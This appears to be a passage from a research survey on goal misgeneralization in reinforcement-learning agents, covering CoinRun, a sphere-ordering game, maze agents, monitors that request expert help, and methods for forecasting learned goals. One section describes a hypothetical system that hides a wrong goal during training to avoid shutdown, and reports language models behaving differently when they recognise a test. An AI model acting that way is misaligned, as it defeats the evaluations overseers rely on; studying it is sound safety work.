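On many shifted levels, the agent runs into the coin by accident, so the episode looks like a success. If this happens in a share $q$ of episodes and a tester draws the levels independently, the chance that $n$ episodes in a row all look correct is $q^n$.

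Armstrong and colleagues' standard agent gives $q=0.5913$, if all its pickups were accidental. That is roughly what the invisible-coin baseline suggested for Shah and colleagues' agents. The chance of seeing only successes is

$$0.5913^5\approx 0.072,\qquad 0.5913^6\approx 0.043,\qquad 0.5913^9\approx 0.009.$$

Someone who watched five levels would have about a 7 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. The chance falls below 5 percent after six levels and below 1 percent after nine.

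This calculation counts every missed coin as a warning, but an agent that dies or gets stuck reveals little about its goal. The wrong goal is easier to see when the agent passes the coin without taking it and reaches the end. Armstrong and colleagues did not count these episodes separately from the other misses. If they made up half of the misses, which occurred in 40.87 percent of levels, a viewer would need to watch 14 levels, not six, to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one.

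Random placement puts many coins off the agent's route, so a tester needs to watch only a few levels to be likely to see a miss. Moving the coin slightly would have made the problem much harder to notice. If the agent had still taken the coin in 95 percent of levels, the tester would have needed to watch 59 levels for a 95 percent chance of seeing even one miss.

Watching the agent's route is more informative than waiting for it to miss the coin. When the coin is on a high ledge, the agent must either change course to get it or carry on without it, so a viewer can learn more from a few levels like this than from a long run of random ones.

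### Following a partner into penalties

A CoinRun agent that misses the coin loses only the coin's reward. The score gives much more evidence of the wrong goal in the three-dimensional game with coloured spheres, where an agent following a misleading partner collected repeated penalties. The game and the agent come from *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (Cultural General Intelligence Team, 2022). "Cultural transmission" here means learning from another player during an episode and remembering the lesson after that player has gone.

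The first sphere a player enters always adds 1 point. Each later sphere adds 1 point if it is next in the correct order and subtracts 1 point if it is not. After a mistake, the player continues as though the wrong sphere had been its first. If an agent follows a partner that always chooses a wrong sphere, it scores $1-9=-8$ after ten spheres.

Shah and colleagues ran the agent in 100 random episodes with each of three partners: an expert that knew the order, a bot that moved at random, and an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere next. With the anti-expert, the agent did far worse than a random policy. A score that low is a sign of skill, because an agent that was lost or standing still would rarely enter enough wrong spheres to get it. A scorer could therefore tell this failure from that of the same agent with its view flipped, which got stuck. No scorer could make that kind of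 distinction in CoinRun.

The less harmful failure would look worse to a newcomer. An agent stuck in one spot looks broken, while one that keeps up with its partner over rough ground and around obstacles appears to be cooperating well. The newcomer does get one clue from the pictures in both papers, which show each player's total score above its head.

The agent had the same clue, because its observations included its past reward, and using it would not have been hard. Shah and colleagues tested the agent with five spheres, and the correct order is a loop that works in either direction. After a penalty, the agent had three spheres to choose from besides the one it had just come from, and two of them would have earned a point. It could have tried one of them, but it kept following its partner.

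Training had given the agent little reason to do anything but follow its partner. The partner bot always visited the spheres in the correct order, although it sometimes disappeared partway through an episode so that the agent had to remember the route. The agent earned no reward for following itself, but the designers added a second training objective that trained its network to track the partner's position. Following the partner and visiting the spheres in the right order therefore went together in training, much as the wall and the coin did in CoinRun.

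Shah and colleagues describe this case as found "in the wild" because nobody had designed the training to produce a wrong goal. They thank Ed Hughes, who co-wrote the original paper, for alerting them to it. But someone still had to script a partner that went the wrong way to reveal the problem. The original team had made a milder change, adding random noise to the bot's movements, which did not expose it. The agent could still work out and remember the best route until the noise exceeded 30 percent.

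The original team had also tested the agent with bots scripted to mislead it. In one episode, the bot showed a correct route for 900 steps and then switched to a wrong one, and the agent switched with it. In another, the bot showed a wrong route and disappeared, and the agent kept following that route on its own. The team presented these episodes as evidence of fidelity, meaning that the agent copied what it had seen. Correct demonstrations provided similar evidence. The loop can run in either direction, and in 1,000 trials, every correct loop the agent completed went in the direction the bot had shown.

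Both readings are reasonable, because a researcher testing whether the agent copies other players will see a success even when the agent fails to pursue the reward. The original team knew about the drawback and, according to Shah and colleagues, suggested training with a wider range of partners so that the agent would learn whom to copy. But the example shows that even an expert can watch an agent pursue a wrong goal and consider it a good result when studying a different question.

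### Measuring whether behaviour has a goal

A newcomer might be able to establish that an agent has a goal, but not whether it is the right one. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) proposed a way to calculate from behaviour alone whether a system has a goal. Under this method, a system is an agent if a goal explains its behaviour better than a fixed rule does, and a device if the rule explains it better. Langosco and colleagues built their definition of goal misgeneralization on this work.

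Each description is a mixture, an average over many candidates weighted by how plausible each was beforehand. For a trajectory $\tau$, candidate rewards $R$ and candidate rules $d$, the two mixtures are

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d),$$

where $\eta$ is the weight of each candidate. If the two descriptions start out equally likely, the probability that the behaviour is goal-directed is

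$$P(\text{agent}\mid\tau)=\frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)+p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)}.$$

Orseau and colleagues tried this on an object moving around a small grid with coloured balloons. When the object ran in circles or turned at each wall, the device description fit much better. The agent description fit better when the object went straight to a balloon. It also fit better when the object took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because the balloon was hard to get to and no simple rule would have led the object there.

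Langosco and colleagues applied the method to four kinds of trajectory in a 20-by-20 gridworld. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so a smaller number means a better explanation.

| Trajectory | $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | Probability of goal-directed behaviour |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Shortest path to the usual goal square, with the goal still there | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
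| Shortest path to the usual goal square, after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Random moves from an unfamiliar starting square | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Shortest path to the goal, wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The second row represents goal misgeneralization. With natural logarithms, its posterior probability is

$$P(\text{agent}\mid\tau)=\frac{e^{-14.1}}{e^{-14.1}+e^{-30}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-15.9}}\approx 0.9999999.$$

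This trajectory is about eight million times as probable under the agent description as under the device description. For the random moves, the same calculation gives $1/(1+e^{3})\approx 0.047$. The published 0.0674 is compatible with this, because the table's values of 72 and 69 are rounded to whole numbers.

The low figure for random moves doesn't mean that a fixed rule explains them well. The script chose among four directions for up to 50 steps, and any sequence of 50 such moves has a negative log probability of $50\ln 4\approx 69.3$. The device description therefore did no better than guessing, and the agent description did slightly worse.

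Langosco and colleagues produced these trajectories with scripts that imitated behaviour they had seen or expected, rather than with trained agents. The exercise therefore checks that the formula sorts clear examples correctly, but it doesn't show how well the formula would handle a real network's messier behaviour.

The same script also produced the trajectories in the first two rows. It takes the shortest path to the usual goal square in both, and only the location of the intended goal differs. Both correctly count as goal-directed under the measure, as does the robust behaviour in the last row. High probabilities therefore can't distinguish a correct goal from a wrong one. This is why the definition of goal misgeneralization also requires a low intended reward, and to check that, someone has to know what the intended reward is.

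The method can also rank candidate goals by how well they explain a trajectory, which would help a newcomer guess what the agent was heading for. But the result depends on which goals and rules observers include and how much weight they give each. Orseau and colleagues therefore call the probability subjective, and they leave open how well it matches human judgement.

CoinRun would be a hard case. "Run right, and jump at gaps" is a simple rule, much like turning at every wall, so a method that allowed rules about gaps and walls might classify the CoinRun agent as a device. If the rules could refer only to individual pixels, describing the same behaviour would take a very long rule, and "it is trying to get to the right" would be the simpler account. Orseau and colleagues make a similar point about the network that picked moves for the Go program AlphaGo. Even when the network only reacts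 to the current board, saying that it wants to win is far shorter than listing its weights.

### When a system can recognise a test

Watching a test is informative only if the system would behave the same way outside it. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that would behave differently. It has a wrong goal but knows people may shut it down if it acts badly, so throughout training it behaves exactly as a system with the intended goal would. Moving the coin would not expose such a system if it recognised the change as a test and fetched the coin for that reason.

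This is a practical concern for current language models. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that its pre-release tests indicate that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Awareness of being tested also seems to affect what some models do. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic's audit of its Claude Mythos 5.2 model linked internal awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 percent of transcripts, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gave almost no estimate of how, or how much, this changed the model's behaviour.

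The effect can make a model look better than it is. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took it in 34 percent of attempts, but in only 7 percent when told at the start of the prompt that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Telling the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same thing lowered its rate only from 57 to 53 percent. peralice calls the result very tentative, and it comes from one task and a couple of days' work.

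A model can also look worse in a test than in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that six models did between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points worse in the test, although they mentioned being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test cases and only 4.6 to 23.5 percent of real ones. Much seemed to depend on what the models thought the test was for. They succeeded in 61.3 percent of the attempts where they correctly guessed it was about respecting warnings, compared with 22.8 percent of those where they took it for a test of resistance to malicious instructions.

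The game agents had no means of recognizing a test and behaving differently because of it. Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agents had no memory, so the same image always gave the same probabilities for each action, whether it came from training, a test or a game that nobody was watching. Shah and colleagues' CoinRun agents and the cultural transmission agent had a memory, but only of what had happened in the game. None of these agents had read about researchers, tests or being shut down, and training had never rewarded them for acting differently under observation. A CoinRun agent could in principle have reacted to a coin in an unusual place, but the test measured that reaction.

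## Whether automatic monitors noticed the misplaced coin

Unlike a human viewer, software that monitors the agent and raises an alarm when something looks wrong might not need to know that the coin matters. Such monitoring would be most useful when designers cannot build a distinguishing level before they deploy the agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that their training methods would not work in that case, and they cite the 2024 study by Trinh and colleagues as an example of another approach.

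### How the agent asked for help

Trinh and colleagues trained two agents with PPO. The first learned on ordinary CoinRun levels. The second, which they call the expert, learned on levels with the coin in a random place and stood in for a human supervisor. The first agent then played shifted levels generated from 1,000 seeds. At each step, a monitor decided whether the agent should act on its own or ask for help, and if the agent asked, the expert chose the action for that step. A run scored 10 if it ended at the coin and 0 otherwise.

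Asking for help takes up a supervisor's time, but the researchers did not lower the score for this because the burden varies so much between applications. They plotted the average score against the percentage of steps at which the agent asked for help, which let them compare monitors that asked equally often.

Five of the monitors measured how unsure the agent was about its next move. The agent's network gives each action $a$ a raw score $z_a$, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities:

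$$p_a=\frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}.$$

The agent then draws its action at random according to these probabilities.

| Measure | The agent asks for help when |
|---|---|
| Maximum probability | Its most likely action has a low probability |
| Maximum logit | Its highest logit is low |
| Sampled probability | The action it has drawn has a low probability |
| Sampled logit | The action it has drawn has a low logit |
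| Entropy | $-\sum_a p_a\ln p_a$ is high, meaning the probabilities are spread over many actions |

Suppose the agent gives moving right a probability of 0.90, jumping right 0.08 and a third action 0.02. The entropy is low, about 0.38. But if the agent draws the jump, the sampled probability is only 0.08, so a monitor using that measure might call the expert when monitors using the others would not. With probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the entropy rises to 1.08.

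The team set thresholds for low and high values by running the agent on ordinary levels, recording each measure at every step, and taking percentiles of the results. With the threshold at the 20th percentile of maximum probability, for instance, the agent asks the expert for help whenever its most likely action has a lower probability than it did at 80 percent of ordinary steps. This method needs no shifted levels, but it causes false alarms, because with the same threshold the agent would ask for help at one step in five on ordinary levels, where nothing is wrong.

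### Requests at the end wall

With any of the five measures, the agent collected more coins than it did alone, even when it asked for help very rarely. The measures did not differ significantly. But most of the requests came at the far right wall, after the agent had passed the coin. Few came when it reached the coin, although the coin's position was what had changed.

Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent may realise at the wall that there is no coin and that the level isn't ending as expected. A simpler explanation is that training never taught the agent what to do at a bare wall, so it could be unsure there even if the coin had no influence on its choices. But running past a coin on a ledge calls for the same moves that earned it rewards throughout training, so an agent with the wrong goal can be quite certain about its next action.

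Counting the requests would not have revealed the problem either. On the shifted levels, a threshold at a given percentile led to requests at very nearly that percentage of steps, about as many as on ordinary levels. The location of the requests was more informative, because a supervisor repeatedly called to a bare wall, with the coin somewhere behind the agent, could have guessed what had gone wrong.

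In CoinRun, asking the expert for help late can still be useful because the coin stays in place and the expert can go back for it. Trinh and colleagues object that waiting until after a mistake defeats the purpose of asking for help. This objection would matter much more in a task where the mistake is permanent.

### Anomaly detectors and random requests

The team next tried to detect unfamiliar situations directly, using a method called Deep SVDD. It trains a separate neural network $\phi$ that turns each input into a point, and fits the points from ordinary levels into as small a sphere as possible. The anomaly score of a new input $x$ is its distance from the sphere's centre $c$:

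$$s(x)=\lVert\phi(x)-c\rVert.$$

One detector received the game image, and the other received the activity in the penultimate layer of the agent's network, just before the output that sets the action probabilities. The researchers expected the detectors to give a high score to a coin in the middle of a level, because the agent had never encountered one there in training.

The detector that used the agent's features helped it collect clearly more coins than the uncertainty measures did, but the detector that used images barely outperformed those measures. Trinh and colleagues think the coin may be too small to stand out among the varied backgrounds, ground colours and monsters. A 5×5-pixel object covers only about 0.6 percent of a 64×64 image. With the feature-based detector, the agent asked for help throughout the level, but the researchers found no correlation between its requests and the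 appearance of the coin.

They also tested a monitor that asked for help at random, with the same probability at every step. It did significantly better than all five uncertainty measures and about as well as the anomaly detectors. The researchers suspect this is because random requests come earlier, when the expert can still guide the agent to the coin.

Suppose the agent reaches the wall after 100 steps and stays there for another 900. A monitor that triggers a help request on 10 percent of the steps will trigger 100 requests. An uncertainty measure might trigger all of them at the wall, whereas a random monitor would trigger about 10 before the agent gets there.

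The number of coins collected is a poor measure of detection, because the monitor that requested help at random detected nothing yet matched the best detector on coins. The detector that used the agent's features may have beaten the uncertainty measures only because it triggered requests for help earlier.

### Monitors trained on shifted levels

Trinh and colleagues trained two monitors with PPO on the shifted levels to find out how much better a monitor could do. These monitors learned when to use the agent's action and when to use the expert's. The researchers call them "skylines" because they show what is possible in principle, but stress that designers would not normally have access to these test levels.

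Both monitors did far better than all the others, and they also did better than the expert playing alone. The image-based monitor asked for help at 11.4 percent of steps when the coin was present and 0 percent when it was absent. The monitor given only the agent's penultimate-layer features asked at 6.1 percent of steps with the coin present and 13.4 percent without it. It tended to ask near ledges, where the agent had to decide whether to jump and how far. Many coins were on ledges, so asking there was a good way to collect them without detecting them.

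The trained monitor's success with images shows that the coin was not too small to detect. The anomaly detector received the same images but no information that a coin in an odd place mattered more than an unusual arrangement of monsters. The trained monitor got that information from the rewards on shifted levels. Anyone with those levels and rewards could discover that something is wrong by scoring the agent on them, without training a monitor.

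### A wider comparison in 2025

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) turned this approach into a benchmark called YRC-Bench. The name refers to yielding and requesting control, because the monitor decides at each step whether the agent or the expert acts. The February 2025 version covers 19 environments, including gridworlds, Procgen games and simulated robot tasks.

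Unlike the 2024 study, the benchmark deducts a fraction $\alpha$ of the expert's average reward per step from the monitor's score for each step the expert controls. If $\alpha=1$, a monitor that always calls the expert scores about zero. The benchmark combines the scores for several values of $\alpha$, since users will differ in how much they value an expert's time.

In the February version, no method performed best in more than 3 of the 19 environments, and random requests again did surprisingly well. In many environments, monitors trained under test conditions still far outperformed those trained only on ordinary levels.

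However, the benchmark provides little evidence about goal misgeneralization, because its CoinRun test changes level difficulty rather than the coin's position. When an agent moves from easy levels to hard ones, its failures will mostly come from lack of skill.

The researchers' method of choosing a monitor also assumes that agents fail through lack of skill. They needed to predict which monitor would work best without using the test levels, so they simulated the test on ordinary levels, with a deliberately undertrained agent playing and the fully trained agent as its expert. An undertrained agent can imitate a lack of skill, but it is a poor model of a skilled agent with the wrong goal, because the skilled agent hardly ever fails on ordinary CoinRun levels. The method also requires some knowledge of how well the agent will score in the test. If the agent ignores moved coins, knowing that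 score would already be a warning.

Even with this milder change, CoinRun was one of two games where the simulation was a notably worse guide than real test results.

### Whether the agent represents the coin

Trinh and colleagues conclude that their agent's internal state probably does not represent the coin. This would explain why the uncertainty measures and the detector that used the agent's features failed to react to the misplaced coin. It would also mean that no monitor, however well designed, could detect a misplaced coin from those features. Evidence on whether other CoinRun agents represent the coin is mixed.

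| Agent | Training | Evidence about the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Hilton and colleagues, 2020 | Original CoinRun, PPO, about 2 billion steps | A feature in the third of five convolutional layers responded to coins on ordinary levels |
| Langosco and colleagues, 2022 | Procgen version, PPO, 200 million steps | The agent missed the coin less often than the invisible-coin baseline, but a visible coin did not significantly change the critic's estimate |
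| Shah and colleagues, 2022 | V-MPO, with a memory | The average reward was nearly identical with the coin visible and invisible |
| Trinh and colleagues, 2024 | Procgen version, PPO | A monitor trained on penultimate-layer features asked for help near ledges rather than near coins |

The 2024 result is weaker evidence than it first appears that the agent's features contained information about the coin. The monitor that used those features asked for help more than twice as often when the coin was absent, but the situations with and without a coin also differed in other ways. Perhaps more of the images without a coin showed difficult ledges, in which case the monitor could have produced these figures without any information about the coin.

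The monitor might also have failed to use information that was available to it. Its training rewarded it for collecting coins, and asking for help near ledges already worked well. If the features contained only weak information about the coin, learning to use that information may have added little reward.

In the 2025 benchmark, Danesh and colleagues found that trained monitors did better in 15 of the 19 environments when their input included the raw observation than when they used only the agent's internal features or action probabilities. They infer that an agent trained only to act alone doesn't develop useful information about its own uncertainty that a monitor can easily extract. This pattern appeared in games and robot tasks without a misplaced coin, so a monitor's difficulty in using an agent's features does not show that one particular object is missing from them.

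The 2020 and 2024 results may also both be correct, because they concern different layers. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton and colleagues found the coin feature in the middle of the network, while Trinh and colleagues looked just before the output. A network could detect a coin in its middle layers and lose that information later because it doesn't affect the next move. Hilton and colleagues also found the other layers much harder to interpret, and the later ones seemed to respond to mixtures of objects, so a signal for the coin might instead survive there in a form that is hard to recognise.

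The agents probably differ too. Langosco and colleagues found that a visible coin did not significantly change the critic's estimate at any stage of a level, even near the end. Their actor and critic share image-processing layers, so this agrees with the 2024 conclusion, although a critic can ignore information those layers contain. In the 2020 agent, the critic's estimate rose even when the agent mistook a background shape for a coin. That agent had trained for ten times as many steps, on a different version of the game and with a different network, and any of these differences could have affected what it learned about coins.

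A direct test would use pairs of images that are identical except that one has the coin erased. Neither the 2020 agent nor the one from Langosco and colleagues has a memory, so one image determines everything the network computes at that step. Let $h_\ell(x)$ be the activity in layer $\ell$ for an image $x$ that contains a coin. Let $x_{-\text{coin}}$ be the same image without the coin, and $x_{-\text{other}}$ the image with the coin but without some irrelevant object of similar size. The effect of the coin, relative to that of the other object, is then

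$$D_\ell=\frac{\lVert h_\ell(x)-h_\ell(x_{-\text{coin}})\rVert}{\lVert h_\ell(x)-h_\ell(x_{-\text{other}})\rVert}.$$

If $D_\ell$ were large in the middle layers but close to zero in the penultimate one, the network would be detecting the coin and then discarding that information. If $D_\ell$ were close to zero in every layer, the network would hardly be responding to the coin. A large value in the penultimate layer would be evidence against the 2024 conclusion. Researchers could then train a simple classifier to tell from that layer whether an image contains a coin, and test it on levels excluded from its training. If the classifier succeeded, a monitor could use the same information.

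Comparing the action probabilities for the same pairs would answer a separate question, whether the coin affects the agent's choices. The comparison should include coins in unfamiliar places as well as beside the wall, and cover agents from both studies. Hilton and colleagues released trained networks for both versions of CoinRun, so researchers could also check how much the version matters.

Some newer methods avoid this problem by training policies that people can read. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes one called SYMPOL, which produces a decision tree, a sequence of simple tests that ends in an action. In its example gridworld, the goal is always in the top right corner and the lava never moves. Reading the tree showed that the agent had not learned to seek the goal in general, before anyone tested it with the goal elsewhere. The agent got stuck when the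 goal or lava was moved, which is closer to a capability failure than to skilled pursuit of the wrong goal. A person also had to read the tree and recognise the problem, and a policy that plays from images, as the CoinRun agents do, would be much harder to express as a tree.

### Finding rival goals with ACE

Armstrong and colleagues looked for ambiguity in the reward instead of signs of trouble in the agent. Their Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE) compares reward-labeled images from ordinary levels with unlabeled images from shifted levels. It then generates different reward functions that could explain the rewards given in training.

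ACE is proprietary, and the paper does not explain its internal workings. It does describe ACE as using diversification, a technique that trains several models on the same data and encourages them to rely on different features. In one common form of this technique, two candidate rewards $R_0$ and $R_1$ must both fit the labelled examples while agreeing as little as possible on the unlabelled ones. Training minimises a quantity such as

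$$L(R_0)+L(R_1)+\lambda A(R_0,R_1),$$

where $L$ measures each candidate's errors on ordinary levels, $A$ measures how much the two agree on shifted levels, and $\lambda$ sets the importance of disagreement. Once the images include a coin away from the wall, one candidate can follow the coin while the other follows the end of the level.

The ACE agent mostly moved right while exploring its 50 shifted levels, and it saved the first 50 time steps of each, for a total of at most 2,500. Each input combined the two most recent images, which showed how the character was moving, with a grey bar that indicated the chosen action.

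The ACE agent, trained on a coin reward that a person had picked by comparing two images, collected 71.70 percent of moved coins, while the standard agent collected 59.13 percent. Armstrong and colleagues call this a more than fourfold improvement because they compare how far each agent exceeded the 55.50 percent collected by a simple policy that had learned nothing. The ACE agent exceeded it by 16.20 percentage points and the standard agent by 3.63. Overall, the ACE agent collected about 21 percent more coins than the standard agent.

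The "prudent" version reached 65.42 percent, achieving about half of the improvement without anyone choosing between the candidates. Some of the gain may have come from training on shifted levels, which the standard agent had not done. Training another agent on the same levels, with only the reward for getting to the right, would help show how much.

ACE needed images from the shifted levels, though not rewards, so somebody had to provide levels with the coin in new places. If all 50 levels had been ordinary, ACE would have had no basis for separating the two rewards. The full version also needed a person who knew that the coin was the goal. That person didn't have to suspect beforehand that the agent might confuse the coin with the end of the level, because seeing the two images side by side could reveal the ambiguity.

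The candidates describe what the training reward might have meant, and ACE would propose the same two whichever goal the standard agent had learned. Armstrong and colleagues still had to watch this agent play to find out that it was running to the right.

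## Whether the proxy goal can be predicted or searched for in advance

The CoinRun, maze, and keys-and-chests tests all began with a person's guess about what might serve as a proxy. Even ACE could separate the coin from the end of the level only after someone had supplied images with the coin in new places. Some researchers have tried to replace the guess by predicting an agent's goal from its training, and others by having a program search for levels where the agent earns much less reward than it could.

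### Forecasting where one mouse would go

In early 2023, a team led by Alex Turner studied one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. In training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5-by-5 block of squares at the top right. Before the team published its results, TurnTrout, in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, asked readers to write down what the mouse would do when the cheese was elsewhere. (TurnTrout is Turner's username.)

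Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, found that the same network steered the mouse to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others. The mouse has to choose at the decision square, where the route to the cheese branches off from the route to the corner. Of 10,000 random mazes, 5,239 had a decision square, and in those the mouse reached the cheese 71.4 percent of the time. Some of the mazes were probably small, with the cheese never far from the corner, which would raise that figure. Even so, a forecast that the mouse always heads for the corner would have been wrong more often than right in these mazes.

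The mouse's choice depended on distance and position. In a follow-up analysis, Peli and Alex, two members of the team, predicted it from three measurements: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right square, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. Their predictions were correct in 82.4 percent of mazes, with a little over a third fewer errors than always predicting that the mouse would go to the cheese. The evidence for the last measurement was weak, because leaving it out made no difference in a second batch of 10,000 mazes.

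For each kind of closeness, one reader had estimated the probability that it would make the mouse more likely to take the cheese, with the other kinds held constant. These estimates can only be roughly compared with the outcome, because the questions excluded mazes with the cheese in its usual region.

| What is close to what | Reader's probability | Outcome |
|---|---:|---|
| Cheese to decision square, in a straight line | 70% | Weak support |
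| Cheese to decision square, in steps | 73% | Strong support |
| Cheese to top right square, in a straight line | 90% | Strong support |
| Cheese to top right square, in steps | 92% | Useful alone, but the effect reversed beside the straight-line distance |
| Decision square to top right square, in a straight line | 35% | No use as a predictor alone |
| Decision square to top right square, in steps | 32% | No use as a predictor alone |

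Other readers also got the general pattern right. One wrote that the mouse would tend to reach the cheese in small mazes or when the cheese was in the top right quarter, and less often as the cheese got farther from the corner. Peli and Alex found that the effect of distance was fairly smooth, though some readers had expected a sharp cutoff, perhaps at about five squares from the cheese.

The forecasts were good, but the readers had a lot of help. They knew that the agent came from a study of goal misgeneralization. They also knew where the cheese had been during training and that the test would move it. They had to predict how the mouse would respond to a particular change, which is easier than working out which change to test.

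The result also makes it harder to describe the mouse's goal. Suppose the cheese is worth $c$ to the mouse and the corner is worth $k$, and they are $d_c$ and $d_k$ steps away. A mouse that discounts later rewards should choose the cheese when

$$c\,\gamma^{d_c}>k\,\gamma^{d_k}.$$

This rule measures distance only in steps, but the best single predictor was a straight-line distance. Peli and Alex suggest that the mouse has several simple habits whose influence varies with the situation. They also describe a single goal that might fit, in which the mouse gets some value at every step for being near the corner and a fixed bonus for the cheese. They doubt that this goal would predict the details.

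### Learning what training leaves behind

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Jason Brown and Edward Young tried to predict an agent's preferences using only a description of its training. Their agents navigated 8-by-8 mazes, each containing a goal object of a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode, while every other step gave a reward of -0.1. When the goal was always a red cross, "go to red things" and "go to crosses" were equally good strategies, much like going to the coin and going to the wall in CoinRun.

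The goals were 12 objects, one for each combination of three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring). Brown and Young trained one agent on each object for 3 million steps. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on a different red or black object. This produced 108 agents, 12 with one stage of training and 96 with two. For their forecasting work, they added 190 agents whose training mazes also contained a distractor, an object that earned no reward.

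Each test maze contained two objects. Adding green and two new shapes brought the total to 24 objects, which made 276 possible pairs. Every agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first, if any.

Nothing in training required these choices to be consistent. An agent could have preferred red crosses to blue rings, blue rings to green diamonds, and green diamonds to red crosses. To check, Brown and Young gave each agent's objects Elo scores, the ratings that chess players use. If two objects have scores $V_A$ and $V_B$, the chance that the agent chooses A is

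$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(V_A-V_B)/400}}.$$

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's favourite in 89.73 percent of the remaining pairs, excluding near ties. A tester who has seen an agent make some choices can therefore predict most of the others from a single ranking.

The rankings also showed traces of earlier training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, as well as crosses. The second stage never included a blue diamond, so its rewards did nothing to remove the preference. Someone with only the records of that stage would not have known to test for it.

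Earlier training could also block a new preference. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to prefer red more strongly, but its preference for crosses was much weaker than that of an agent trained only on the red cross. Going for red objects already worked, so the agent had little to gain by learning the shape. When two goals shared a feature, reversing the training order could change the final preferences considerably.

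### How latent policy gradients make a forecast

Brown and Young call their forecasting method latent policy gradients. It replaces the network, which has 4.8 million parameters, with ten numbers that change during a simulated version of training. To forecast one agent's choices, the method works as follows:

1. Describe each object by a list $\phi$ of ten zeros and ones, one for each of the four colours and six shapes. A red cross has a one for red and a one for cross.
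2. Set the ten numbers, $w$, to the same starting value. The agent's value for an object is $v=\phi\cdot Sw$. The matrix $S$ controls how quickly each feature gains value and how far training on one feature affects the others.
3. Simulate the first stage of training. If $v$ is the value of the goal, the simulated agent reaches it with probability $p=e^v/(1+e^v)$ and otherwise reaches nothing. Change $w$ in 100 small steps to increase $p+\tau h(p)$, where $h(p)$ is largest when $p$ is one half. This second term keeps the simulated agent from becoming perfectly reliable.
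4. If there is another stage, repeat the simulation with its goal, starting from the $w$ that the previous stage produced. This is how old preferences carry over.
5. For a test with objects $a$ and $b$, predict that the agent reaches $a$ with probability $e^{v_a}/(e^{v_a}+e^{v_b}+1)$, where the 1 stands for reaching neither.

The matrix, $\tau$ and the starting value together have 57 adjustable numbers, shared by all agents. The researchers chose these numbers by fitting the method's forecasts to the choices of agents they had already tested. The method can then make a forecast for a new sequence of goals without anyone training an agent on it.

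When there is no distractor, the direction of each change in $w$ is fixed, and its size depends on

$$(1-\tau v)\,p\,(1-p).$$

The goal's value $v$ stops changing when it reaches $1/\tau$, which is about 1.43 with the fitted $\tau$ of 0.698. At that value, the simulated agent reaches its goal about 81 percent of the time.

Suppose an agent trains only on a red cross and then has to choose between a blue cross and a red ring. With the published numbers, the method predicts that it will reach the blue cross in about 58 percent of episodes, the red ring in 9 percent and neither in 33 percent. Shape matters far more than colour in this prediction because the cross feature gained value fastest.

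The table compares the method with simpler ones on training sequences not used to fit it. The error measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the observed ones, so lower is better.

| Method | Held-out sequences | Two stages, after fitting to one | With distractors, after fitting without |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| The same, ignoring the order of stages | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
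| The same, using only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Equal chances for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

Fitting a separate ranking to each agent's own test results gives an error of 0.092, the lowest possible for any ranking-based method. The forecasts therefore close more than three quarters of the gap between guessing and that limit. On the sequences used for fitting, the method correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.71 percent of clear cases. Its error hardly rose on held-out sequences, so its accuracy there was probably similar. Ignoring the first stage made the forecasts much worse, but ignoring the order of the stages made little difference overall.

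This is good evidence that wrong goals can be predictable, at least in a small world. But Brown and Young built colour and shape into the game and listed them as features for the method, so it did not have to discover them. The method had no feature for position, so it could not have predicted a preference for the top right corner. It also needed test results from many similar agents. To use it on CoinRun, somebody would have had to think of the coin and the wall as separate features, train a collection of agents and test them with the coin away from the wall, and those tests would already have revealed the problem.

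### Why colour won in one maze and shape in another

These agents generally relied more on shape than colour, but the 2022 mouse, after training on a yellow line, preferred a yellow gem to a red line. Generalising from either result would have led to a wrong prediction about the other.

Brown and Young attribute their result to a known tendency of convolutional networks, the kind used for images, to classify objects by shape. But the 2022 mouse also had a convolutional network, so this tendency alone can't explain the difference.

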